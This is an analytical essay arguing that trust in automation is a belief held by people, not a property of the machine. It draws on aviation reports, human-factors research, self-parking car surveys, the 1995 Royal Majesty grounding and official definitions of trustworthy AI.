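# Trust in automation as a belief held by people and not a property of the system

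## Where the claim comes from and what its words mean

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot, a program that reads medical scans or a car that parks itself. Some researchers in aviation hold that trust belongs to the people who deal with the machine, and that reliability and competence are properties of the machine itself. They therefore object when engineers and executives speak, as they often do, of building trust into a machine.

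Two American documents state the claim most plainly. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) says that trust "is not an innate characteristic of a system" and that people perceive it and arrive at it through evidence and experience. In *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), Andrew Lacher, a strategist at the nonprofit research company MITRE, described well-founded trust as the status a system has "in the mind of human beings".

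These two documents are closely related, so they don't count as two independent findings. Lacher and two co-authors first presented the framework in March 2014, but the 2017 version takes its definitions of trust and trustworthiness from the Council's committee. Both documents also use the same analogy, the rule that lets twin-engined airliners fly farther from a diversion airport as their engines prove reliable. Both groups offer a way of dividing up the subject, and neither ran an experiment.

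### The aviation committee's problem

The committee wanted to know what kept "increasingly autonomous" aircraft systems out of everyday use in American airspace. Much of the obstacle was the way aviation approves equipment. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it will serve its purpose. Certification is the regulator's approval, which flight operations require. Under the guidance of the time, software developers were expected to examine and test every logic path. All of this assumes repeatability, meaning that the same input should give the same output, within some measurement error.

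Adaptive systems break the assumption that the same input always produces the same response, because they learn and their responses change over time. Nondeterministic systems may respond differently to identical inputs even without learning. A tester who repeats a trial and gets a different result can't tell from that alone whether anything has gone wrong. The National Research Council committee still thought both kinds of system were worth pursuing for their performance, and called for new ways to test them.

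The committee listed trust as a barrier separate from the lack of better tests, and described verification, validation and certification as "necessary but not sufficient" for stakeholders to trust advanced systems of these kinds. It reasoned that such a system is attractive because it can cope with inputs nobody foresaw, which exhaustive testing over given conditions doesn't cover. People would have to trust it roughly as they trust a colleague or an organisation, by estimating the limits of what it will do in a situation nobody has rehearsed. The committee admitted that certifiers, who also needed this trust, did not yet know how to acquire it.

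This is an argument by analogy, and the chapter has little data to support it. The closest evidence is a 2011 survey in which 63 percent of the public would support cargo aircraft with no pilot on board, but only 8 percent would support passenger aircraft flown that way. With a pilot on board who could intervene, support rose to 90 percent for cargo and 77 percent for passenger aircraft. A pilot may well make the flight safer, so the rise alone is weak evidence about perception. The gap between cargo and passenger aircraft is better evidence, since it depends on how much harm a failure would do and could exist even if both aircraft had identical machinery.

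### People, machine and environment

Lacher's framework has three factors. The first is people, including operators, developers, buyers, regulators and the general public. Each forms a view of the machine from evidence they observe, evidence others present to them, and their own experience and culture. He suggests, for example, that a teenager who grew up with tablets will be more confident than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil when a car parallel-parks itself.

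He gives no figures for this illustration. Dikmen and Burns (2017) provide a little support for it. They surveyed Tesla drivers and found that trust in Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, decreased with age. But Tesla drivers are an unusual group, and most of them probably don't maintain their own cars.

The second factor in MITRE's framework is the machine, and here the framework makes its main distinction, between the machine's competence and people's confidence in it. A machine's competence depends on its architecture and on how well its developers did their work, and it exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Lacher calls competence "an engineering trait" and confidence "a human trait". Testing partly connects the two, because a test estimates competence and its result affects people's confidence. But people also watch the machine in ordinary operation, and they want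 to see it do the right thing for the right reasons.

The third factor, the environment, sets the circumstances in which people judge the machine and supplies the data that reach its sensors. Lacher counts correct perception of the surroundings as part of competence, so a machine's competence always depends on where it operates and under what conditions. A parking system may manage a dry street at noon and fail on the same street under snow.

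### The terms, applied to a car that parks itself

A parking assistant uses sensors to find a gap and a computer to steer the car into it. Its *competence* is what it can actually do. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tried to estimate this in 2015 by having four drivers park on a closed course with and without assistance. Korosec (2015) reported in *Self-parking tech vs. drivers* that, across five car models, drivers using the systems struck the kerb 81 percent less often, finished 10 percent faster and needed 47 percent fewer manoeuvres. Some systems left the wheels half an inch from the kerb, although AAA recommends six to eight inches. The trial was small, and its results do not change how well the cars can park on a real street.

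*Reliability* is a narrower term, meaning the probability that a system performs a stated function under stated conditions for a stated time. A car that gets into the parking space every time, but stops half an inch from the kerb, is very reliable at parking even though it will scrape its wheels.

*Trust* is the driver's expectation that the system will get her car into the space, when she can't be certain it will and a dent would matter to her. Lee and See (2004) point out in *Trust in Automation* that trust arises only where a person depends on the system for a goal of her own, so a passer-by who predicts that a stranger's car will park neatly isn't trusting it. *Reliance* is behaviour, in this case pressing the button and letting the car steer. A driver may trust the system and still park by hand because the street is empty and the button is a bother, or rely on it with little trust because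 she has a sprained wrist.

*Authority* is what the system may do without a person's approval. A system that steers into a parking bay while the driver covers the brake has a little authority. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon has more, since it moves the car across a car park to an owner who supervises from a phone. *Trustworthiness* is how much trust a system deserves given its competence, its authority and the harm its failures can cause, so it can change while the software stays the same. For example, sensors that are good enough with a driver in the seat may not be good enough without one. In NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), investigators at the American road-safety regulator counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among about 2.6 million cars. They attributed the damage to limits in how the system senses its surroundings and to how it responds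 to blocked cameras and parking gates. Nobody was hurt. The same level of competence deserves more trust at car-park speeds than on a motorway, because failures at low speed usually do less harm.

*Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do. *Overtrust* exceeds it and *distrust* falls short of it. Distrust therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because someone who thinks poorly of a poor system has calibrated trust. AAA's *Consumer Skepticism Toward Active Driving Features Justified* (2022) shows how hard it can be to tell distrust from calibrated trust. AAA's earlier tests had found that driving-assistance systems failed to hold their lane consistently on real roads, which justifies wariness of those systems. But the survey's finding that 85 percent of people were fearful or unsure was about fully self-driving cars. Of the same public, 12 percent wrongly believed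 that they could already buy one and 53 percent didn't know. A test of lane-keeping can't show that trust was calibrated for a different product that people mostly had to imagine.

*Misuse* and *disuse* are errors of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation where one should not. A driver can misuse her car in good faith by letting it reverse into a bay that its sensors can't read. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. *Complacency* is checking less than the error rate and the stakes call for, as when the driver reads her messages while the car backs up. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is trustworthy for a stated use, held by those who must authorise it, such as a regulator, rather than by the people who use it.

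### From Sheridan to research on AI

Most of this vocabulary is older than the aviation reports. Lee and See trace the idea to Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975, and again with a co-author in 1984, that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. Bonnie Muir took up the idea in 1987, and Lee and See cite her among their sources for calibration, the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. In laboratory work published in 1996, Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators who distrusted the automation preferred to do the control task by hand.

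Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from three ways it goes wrong, which they called misuse, disuse and abuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's poor reliance on automation may begin with a designer's or manager's decision. The terms spread quickly, and within four years Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) were using misuse and disuse in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory.

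Lee and See's 2004 review connected this work to the much larger literature on trust between people, and defined trust as an attitude. It examined trust from organisational, sociological, interpersonal, psychological and neurological perspectives. Aviation writers clearly drew on the review. MITRE's framework, for example, cites it and uses the same list of perspectives with "cultural" added.

Researchers in artificial intelligence approached the question differently. In *Trust and Autonomous Systems* (2013), the papers of an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence symposium, the organisers asked what metrics for trust existed for evaluating machines, and suggested reliability and repeatability as possible factors. By the aviation committee's definition, these are properties of the machine, and an engineer could measure both without learning whether anybody trusts it. Lacher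 and his co-authors presented their framework at the same association's spring symposium a year later.

Some writers continued to describe trust as something built into a system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, collected examples from industry and policy writing, including a General Electric technology chief's claim that none of the promise of intelligent systems matters "unless you have built-in trust". Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, replied that design and testing alone cannot produce any important kind of trust. His definition of trustworthiness separates the system from its users less cleanly than Lacher's does, because it also requires that the people who work with the system dependably employ it correctly. A parking assistant that steers perfectly would not meet this definition if drivers found its controls too confusing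 to use correctly.

### Good systems unused, bad systems relied on

Surveys about self-parking cars suggest that trust does not simply follow from competence, so better engineering alone may not bring the right amount of use. Only one driver in four told AAA that they would trust the technology to park their car, while about 80 percent were confident in their own parallel parking. Korosec also cites a J.D. Power survey from the same summer in which 39 percent of consumers did not want automatic parking in their next car, but 82 percent would like parking assistance that left them in manual control. An engineer who took these answers as a judgment of the steering would set out to improve a system that already parked better than the drivers.

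The evidence for disuse here is suggestive at best. Saying you wouldn't trust a feature is different from owning it and leaving it off, and Korosec notes that some consumers just see no need for it. Ford, which sold such a system, disputed that drivers were wary of the feature. A company spokesperson told Fox Business, in *AAA: Drivers Are Leery of Self-Parking Cars*, that 65 percent of respondents in a poll for Ford would be more likely to buy a car that helped them parallel park. But the poll covered only younger consumers, and wanting help with parking doesn't mean trusting a car to do it. Lee and See cite a firmer case from industry, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit the mills could have had from them.

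Design can also cause disuse, even when the machine detects what it should. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an obstacle is present in one parking manoeuvre out of a hundred, and the sensor detects every obstacle but also triggers a warning in 5 percent of the clear manoeuvres. In a hundred manoeuvres the driver hears about six warnings, of which about five are false, so she may well start to ignore them.

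Trusting automation too much has done more visible harm than trusting it too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Muir and Moray found in their experiments that operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, which may help explain why such errors last. Monitoring less saves effort when the system is competent, but when the system is failing, operators miss the evidence that they should stop trusting it. A campaign to raise trust would make that problem worse.

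## What belongs to the person and what belongs to the system

Overtrust and distrust are possible only if a person's trust can come apart from what the machine can do. The argument that it can, and that trust is therefore no part of the machine, has four premises:

1. Two people can trust the same system to different degrees at the same time.
2. One person's trust in a system can change while the system stays the same.
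3. A system can change while a person's trust in it stays the same.
4. No intrinsic property of a system behaves like this.

Trust is therefore not an intrinsic property of the system. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever else exists. A ship's mass is intrinsic, but its distance from the nearest island isn't, because that distance would change if the island moved.

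Two people can trust the same system differently. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car, where a body protecting public safety might tolerate less risk of injury than the insurer or the manufacturer does. Disagreement alone doesn't show that trust belongs to the person, because people disagree about intrinsic properties too. Two passengers can guess different masses for the same ship, but the ship has only one mass, so at least one of them is wrong. Trust is like the guesses. If one passenger trusts the autopilot and the other doesn't, both facts hold at once, and the autopilot has no trust of its own for either passenger to be wrong about. One of them may well be wrong about the autopilot's competence, but competence is separate from trust.

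Tate also gives an example of how trust might change while the machine doesn't. When American Airlines brought the redesigned Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This news didn't change the aircraft. Tate thinks it was irrelevant to regulators, but that the public might well have counted it in the aircraft's favour. He has no figures to show that anyone's trust rose, but his premise is only that trust can change while the machine stays the same, and it's hard to deny that such news could sway somebody. The argument depends mainly on this premise, because an intrinsic property can't change unless the thing that has it changes.

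The fact that trust can survive a change in the system doesn't show that trust isn't intrinsic to the system, because many intrinsic properties survive changes of other kinds. A ship keeps its mass when somebody reprograms its autopilot, for instance. That fact is useful against the narrower view that trust is just competence or reliability. Refuting that view requires a case in which competence changed a great deal and trust did not. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 is a good test.

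### Thirty-three hours on the wrong course

The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people. Its autopilot could follow a programmed route and correct for wind and current as long as it received accurate positions from a GPS receiver, which was normally correct to within 100 metres.

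At 12:52 that afternoon the receiver lost its satellite data because the antenna cable had disconnected. The data came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and here it did not account for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest, while the bridge displays continued to show it on its planned route. When the ship struck a shoal east of Nantucket Island at 22:25 on 10 June, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, an error some three hundred times the receiver's normal one.

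The receiver did signal the change. It gave a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, then displayed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite position. The letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, but the screen was only about three inches high. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, each indicator was about one-sixth the size of the position figures around it. Every watch officer testified that he had not seen the letters, although all of them knew what the letters meant. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using coordinates from the same screen.

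Several louder warnings also failed. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. This receiver kept sending positions and marked them as invalid with a status code that the autopilot did not read. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoned position, and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both devices were now using the same compass and speed readings, so they made the same error and the alarm did not sound. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbour setting. The NTSB thought that at the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

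Earlier GPS faults had made the map on the radar display jump about and had usually set off the loud alarm, so to the crew a steady map and no alarm looked like good reception. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought it unnecessary to compare two independent sources of position because the GPS had been reliable for years. A second source, the land-based radio navigation system Loran-C, was working on the bridge the whole time, and it showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to explain, because by then the ship must have been many miles west of the position on the GPS screen. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate comparisons.

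The last few hours are the best evidence that the officers trusted the displayed position and weren't merely failing to look at it. At about 18:45 the chief officer detected a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He couldn't identify it by eye because of glare on the water, but he accepted it as the right buoy because the GPS position agreed. It was probably another buoy about 15 miles away. After 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket and which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. The second officer, now on watch, took no action. He never found the next buoy either, but he told the master that he had seen it. He doubted the radar before the GPS, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked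 up the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and within about a quarter of an hour the ship was aground.

The crew had gone on using the false position for about thirty-three and a half hours after the receiver first lost its satellites. (The NTSB writes of more than 34 hours, which fits the time since the ship left the pier.)

The case has some weaknesses as a test of the premise. The investigators could mostly establish only that the crew relied on the GPS, and an officer may plot GPS positions out of habit without having much of a view about them. The second officer's explanation tells us more about his trust, but he had just misled his captain and had good reason to make his conduct sound sensible. The master relied partly on his officers' word that they had passed the buoys, so some of his trust was in them. Even so, the case supports the premise well, because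 the system became far worse at finding the ship's position and there is no sign that anyone on the bridge trusted it less until the end.

How much to blame the officers is a separate dispute. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists their overreliance on the automation first, followed by the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) question the blame placed on the officers. They cite research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly and come to see reliable systems as trustworthy, and note that the board still faulted the officers for missing the signs. If they are right that an ordinary crew would have done much the same, the premise is stronger, because it would then be normal for a system's competence to fall without people's trust in it falling too.

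A system still affects trust through the evidence it gives people. The steady map helped keep the officers' trust up, and the grounding destroyed it within minutes. But that trust was a belief the officers held, not a property of the system.

### Trust as a relation

The argument shows only that trust is not intrinsic to the system. Trust could still be a relation between a person and the system, which is a common view among people who study trust. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a relation between someone who trusts and someone or something trusted, within a restricted scope. The second officer, for example, trusted the GPS receiver to give the ship's position but not to find buoys.

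Trust is always trust in something, so a full description of a person's trust has to mention the system and the task. The claim that trust belongs to people and not to the system is therefore too strong if it means that the system plays no part.

But relations differ in where a change in them can come from. The distance between a ship and an island changes if either of them moves. When a mountain becomes famous for its beauty, however, all of the change happens in the people who admire it, and a geologist could examine every rock without finding any trace of it. If the mountain lost its summit in an eruption, people might admire it less, but only after they saw or heard about the loss.

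Trust, like admiration, can't be found by examining only its object. An engineer who examined every circuit on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge could have found the loose cable and worked out how wrong the position would become, but she would have had to ask the second officer or watch what he did to learn how much he trusted it. The aviation committee needed only this weaker claim. It wanted to know why good test results might not be enough for people to accept a system, and the reason is that testing a system doesn't measure anyone's trust in it.

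### Trustworthiness is not intrinsic either

A more serious difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to trustworthiness, which aviation writers usually treat as a property of the machine. MITRE judges trustworthiness by a system's authority and the consequences of its actions as well as its competence, so a regulator who gives a system more authority can make it less trustworthy without changing how it works.

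If trustworthiness depends on authority, there is a small problem with MITRE's own advice. MITRE recommends restricting a new system at first and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows, so that the system's authority matches the trustworthiness it has demonstrated. But each increase in authority would also change the trustworthiness it has to match. The advice makes sense if the regulator considers one proposed grant of authority at a time and asks whether the system would be trustworthy with that much authority. MITRE's conclusion comes close to this, because it ties authority to demonstrated competence in the circumstances.

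Tate's definition moves trustworthiness further from the machine. For Tate, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three criteria:

- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are supposed to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

Tate illustrates the requirement about users with a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Such a car can't be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. He also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, costs rose, detection rates did not improve, and in some cases patients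 did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system did its job well while the antenna was connected, but it did something undesirable when the receiver labeled dead-reckoned positions as GPS positions. It failed most plainly on the requirement about users. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training and no exam, and the cruise line did not buy the classroom and simulator courses that the autopilot's manufacturer sold. The manufacturer had already warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

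By Tate's definition, the cruise line could have made the system more trustworthy just by training its officers. Trust also affects trustworthiness. An officer who overtrusts a system tends to become complacent and check it less, and this incorrect use makes the system less trustworthy. Tate accepts that how well people and machines perform together often depends directly on how inclined the people are to rely on the machine.

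This is a good objection to placing trust entirely in the mind and trustworthiness entirely in the machine. But the two are still different, because everyone can be wrong about whether a system is trustworthy. On the evening of 10 June, all the officers trusted the displayed position, although it was not trustworthy. Authority, consequences and users' habits lie outside the equipment, but an investigator can still establish them as facts, and a crew can be mistaken about them. By Tate's definition, the crew's trust affected how trustworthy the system was, but that did not make their trust correct. If anything, the more they overtrusted the system, the less trustworthy it was. The useful distinction is therefore between what people expect of a system and what would justify that expectation.

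Competence comes closest of the terms in this debate to being a property of the machine alone, but even competence is relative to conditions. It resembles the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even on a shelf because it would break if dropped. Likewise, a GPS receiver still in its box can be competent at finding positions in the open sea, though it needs an antenna and satellites to find any.

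Whether MITRE's or Tate's definition is better depends on its purpose. An accident investigator may prefer MITRE's, because it lets her say that equipment deserved trust and that its users misused it. An official deciding whether to put a system into service should prefer Tate's, because real people will operate the system with whatever training they have.

### "Trusted" in computer security

Computer security has its own use of the word "trusted". Security engineers call a component trusted when a security policy depends on it, so that the component's failure could break the policy. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s helped make this usage standard. They gave the name "trusted computing base" to all the parts of a computer system responsible for enforcing its security policy. A program that checks passwords is trusted in this sense because an intruder who subverts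 it can get in. Even if the engineers think the program is badly written, it remains trusted until they redesign the system so that security no longer depends on it.

Security engineers can call a component "trusted" without anyone believing in it and without claiming that it is reliable. This usage is compatible with the view that trust is something people have, because it only describes the component's place in a design. It isn't an intrinsic property of the component either, since it depends on the security policy. The same program may be trusted under a policy that protects the users' files, but not under one that protects only the machine's clock. The label is closer to a warning than to praise, and engineers generally want the trusted part of a system to be small so that they can examine it thoroughly.

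Safe navigation on the *Royal Majesty* depended on its GPS receiver in much the same way that a security policy depends on a trusted component. The autopilot accepted positions from only one receiver at a time, and its designers had not made it compare GPS with Loran-C. The ship's course would have depended on the GPS receiver even if every officer on board had thought it useless. This is closer to what human factors researchers call reliance than to what they call trust, except that a designer has made the choice in advance. In this sense, designers build trust into a system whenever they make it depend on a component that nothing else checks, and they should usually try to do this less.

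### Whether designers can build trust in

Engineers and executives speak of building trust into a system. Tate's main example is the "Trust V", a method that Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger published in 2016. The name recalls the V-model of systems engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Tate quotes their claim that "trust, like quality, must be built into the system" and not added afterwards. They say developers should start this work when they first decide how people will use the system, and continue throughout its life. At each phase, developers choose "trust methods" to instil confidence that the system will perform correctly, and customers, end users and contractors negotiate which methods to use.

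Tate replies that Palmer and Zwillinger first say they mean building systems people *could* trust, but then write of building in trust. He thinks the change matters because it suggests that the right design will automatically produce the right trust. In his view, no existing method lets designers create the necessary trust in advance. They would often have to negotiate it through a lot of trial and error, finding out how customers, users and the public come to trust the system appropriately. A maker working alone in a workshop, by contrast, can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch.

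Much of this dispute is about wording. If "trustworthiness" replaces "trust" in the sentence about quality, Tate has little left to object to. He says that designers must settle how people and machine will work together while they are designing the hardware and software, because later changes to training or the interface usually can't fix mistakes in this. Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger make much the same complaint about adding trust after the fact, and neither side thinks that good test results are enough.

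But they also disagree about whether a designer can predict how a given feature will affect people's confidence, and rewording won't settle that. Tate points out that writers often assume transparency produces trust without explaining how. He thinks the relationship is far from simple, and he cites Palmer and Zwillinger themselves in support. His claim that no adequate method exists is still only an assertion, because he did not survey or test the methods, and he wrote in 2021.

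The slogan that nobody can build trust into a system is also too strong if taken literally. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot showed the ship's position on a detailed map, which the NTSB called "a very salient and seemingly accurate picture" and offered as a possible reason why the officers did not realise they were off course. If that is right, the design produced trust very effectively, but that trust did not fall when the system's competence fell. Tate's wording allows for this, since he denies only that designers can build in "any important kind" of trust. A more exact version of his claim would be that design can raise or lower trust but can't by itself make trust appropriate.

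The wording also has practical consequences. Tate quotes a 2020 report by Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz, which says that the Pentagon's testing should "build trust" with the commander who deploys a system and with the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Tate replies that the commander needs assurance before authorising the system, while the operator needs to rely on it in the right circumstances, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test results. A programme with a single budget line for "trust" could easily pay for the tests and leave out the training. Tate would replace talk of trust with assurance cases, which are explicit arguments from evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

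### Official definitions of trustworthy AI

Governments and standards bodies write mostly about "trustworthy" AI and only secondarily about trust, and their definitions of trustworthiness differ a good deal. The European Commission's expert group on AI, in its 2019 ethics guidelines, described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. NIST, the American standards agency, lists seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), several of which combine more than one quality. Máté and colleagues break them down into qualities that include validity, reliability, safety, security, resilience, transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), which the same paper quotes, has a much shorter definition of trustworthiness, "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

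All of these definitions make trustworthiness depend partly on things outside the system, though not on how much people trust it. The European definition requires a system to be lawful, so a program that is lawful in one country and unlawful in another could be trustworthy only in the first. Accountability concerns the people and organisations who must answer for a system at least as much as it concerns the software.

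The ISO/IEC definition depends most openly on people. If stakeholders expect more of a system, it becomes less trustworthy without having changed. On a literal reading, a system also qualifies as trustworthy if all its stakeholders expect it to be poor and somebody verifies that it is no worse than they expected. "Expectations" could more sensibly be read as requirements that stakeholders are entitled to set, but the definition would then need a standard for which requirements are reasonable, and it doesn't include one.

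Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who study AI regulation, make a related argument that the European Union's AI Act conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The two ideas overlap, since risk must be part of trustworthiness if MITRE is right that trustworthiness depends on the consequences of failure. But calling a risk acceptable reports a decision, usually a regulator's, that the benefits to society are worth the possible harm. Someone whose claim for welfare benefits is processed by an automated system wants to know whether it will handle her claim correctly, and she can't learn that from an acceptable error rate across the whole population. The regulator can also be wrong, and if "trustworthy" just meant "acceptable to the regulator", nobody could say that the regulator had approved an untrustworthy system.

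Máté and colleagues looked for a common core beneath these differences. They collected 128 works on trustworthiness, mainly in autonomous systems and neighbouring fields, and found no agreed list of characteristics. Some works listed five and one listed more than forty. They attributed the disagreement to differences in what each work counts as an autonomous system, which features of autonomy it emphasises, whose point of view it takes, and how dangerous the application is.

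Máté and colleagues then proposed two "pillars". *Ability* is the system's capacity to do dependably what its designers intend. *Assessability* is how well the people concerned can evaluate that ability and justify their confidence in it. They sorted twenty works under the two headings, and seventeen have something under both. This isn't strong evidence of agreement, because they did the sorting themselves and describe it as an interpretation, not as proof of convergence. Six of the works present their criteria as a key to trust, seven as a key to trustworthiness, and seven as a key to both. Many of these writers therefore use much the same criteria for people's trust and for systems' trustworthiness.

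The model's two pillars, ability and assessability, do not include privacy or fairness. The pillars concern whether a system does what its designers intend, whereas privacy and fairness limit what the designers ought to intend, so Máté and colleagues would add them where the application calls for them. This division is clear, but it means that a surveillance system that reliably does something terrible, and whose operators can confirm that it does, would satisfy both pillars until somebody added a requirement that ruled it out.

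How easily a system can be assessed also depends on who is assessing it. For more than thirty hours, the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver displayed letters showing that it had changed mode. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the figures beside them every hour, but they did not notice the change. An inspector looking for the letters would have found them at once.

The paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how easily trust and trustworthiness get confused again. Máté and colleagues draw up one list of characteristics for users and consider separately what certification agencies need. They remove safety, security and accountability from the users' list because they consider these not directly relevant to users' trust in a vacuum cleaner, and they add privacy because some models carry cameras. They also want stakeholders to confirm that the resulting trustworthiness scores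 correlate with the trust they feel. This is a reasonable way to find out what users care about, but the wrong way to measure trustworthiness. A dangerous battery makes a vacuum cleaner less trustworthy even if its owner has never thought about batteries, and a score that has to agree with the owner's trust can't reveal that this trust is misplaced.

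## Whether trust is a belief, an attitude or something more

MITRE's framework calls trust a belief, while Lee and See, whose review it cites, call it an attitude. Beliefs and attitudes both belong to people, so trust is distinct from a machine's competence under either definition. But the choice affects what anyone measuring trust should ask people. It also bears on an older dispute among philosophers, some of whom think nobody can trust a machine.

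### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations that involve uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. To explain why they say "attitude", they borrow a chain of four steps from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. A person's *beliefs* are the information she has, from her own experience and from other people. Her *attitude* is an evaluation of what she believes, and it includes feeling. The attitude leads her to form an *intention*, which becomes *behaviour* if her circumstances allow it. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in this chain and reliance as the behaviour.

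Suppose two operators at a chemical plant read the same test report and both believe that an automatic pump controller fails about once a year. One finds this reassuring, but the other keeps thinking about the yearly failure and feels uneasy whenever she switches the controller on. If trust is a belief about how often the controller fails, they trust it equally. On Lee and See's account, they trust it to different degrees, which is closer to how most people would describe them.

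There are still reasons to call trust a belief. A belief, unlike a feeling such as unease, can be true or false, so an operator who expects one failure a year and gets twenty is clearly mistaken. Calling her unease excessive requires a standard for how uneasy a given failure rate should make her. Lee and See's definition is also worded like a belief, since people believe *that* a machine will help them but have attitudes *towards* it. Their definition probably makes most sense as an expectation together with the feelings that come with it.

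Separating trust from intention and behaviour matters more. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied trust in organisations, defined it in 1995 as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition of trust, but they class it as an intention, which comes one step after the attitude they define as trust. An operator might feel sure of the controller but refuse to leave it in charge because an overflow would get her fired. She trusts it by Lee and See's definition, but not by a literal reading of the 1995 one.

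*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the willingness in Mayer's definition as an attitude, a readiness in principle to take risks, and places it inside Mayer's larger model. In that model, a person's trust comes from her judgement of how trustworthy the other party is, which is affected by her general propensity to trust. She weighs her trust against the risk she perceives and acts on it if the trust is greater. The outcome then affects her next judgement. On this reading, the worried operator does trust the controller but thinks the risk is too high. Experiments cannot determine where to draw the line between trust and what follows from it, but researchers who draw it in different places will count different people as trusting.

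Some recent writers mix up trust as a mental state with trust as an action without noticing. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a guide for people who test military systems, describes trust as a cognitive state, then defines it as a state in which a person gives the trusted party power over some of her goals, believing that she could not have achieved them better alone. Because giving power to something is an action, this definition includes more than a cognitive state. The guide also mentions that academics have produced more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology.

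### An operator with no time

Suppose the pump controller takes forty seconds to set up, and a valve sticks when the tank is thirty seconds from overflowing. The operator believes the controller handles stuck valves well, trusts it, and had intended to use it the next time a valve stuck. She works the valve by hand because she doesn't have time to set up the controller. Someone who saw only her behaviour would record that she did not rely on the automation and might conclude that she distrusted it.

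Lee and See mention operators in this position, and others who trust the automation but find it takes more effort to engage than it saves. Whether operators rely on automation can also depend on their self-confidence. John Lee and Neville Moray (1994) asked operators how much they trusted an automatic controller and how confident they were of doing its job themselves. On their account, an operator will rely on the automation if her trust exceeds her self-confidence. Suppose an experienced operator rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 8, while a trainee gives ratings of 4 and 2. By this rule, the experienced operator will work by hand and the trainee will use the controller, even though the trainee trusts it much less.

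Students may do something similar with chatbots. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a study in which students thought aloud about answers from human experts and from AI, and then gave interviews. They trusted the experts more and rated them more highly as sources of knowledge, but social barriers kept them from consulting the experts, and they relied more on the AI. The interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that increasing people's trust in experts would not lead them to consult experts more often.

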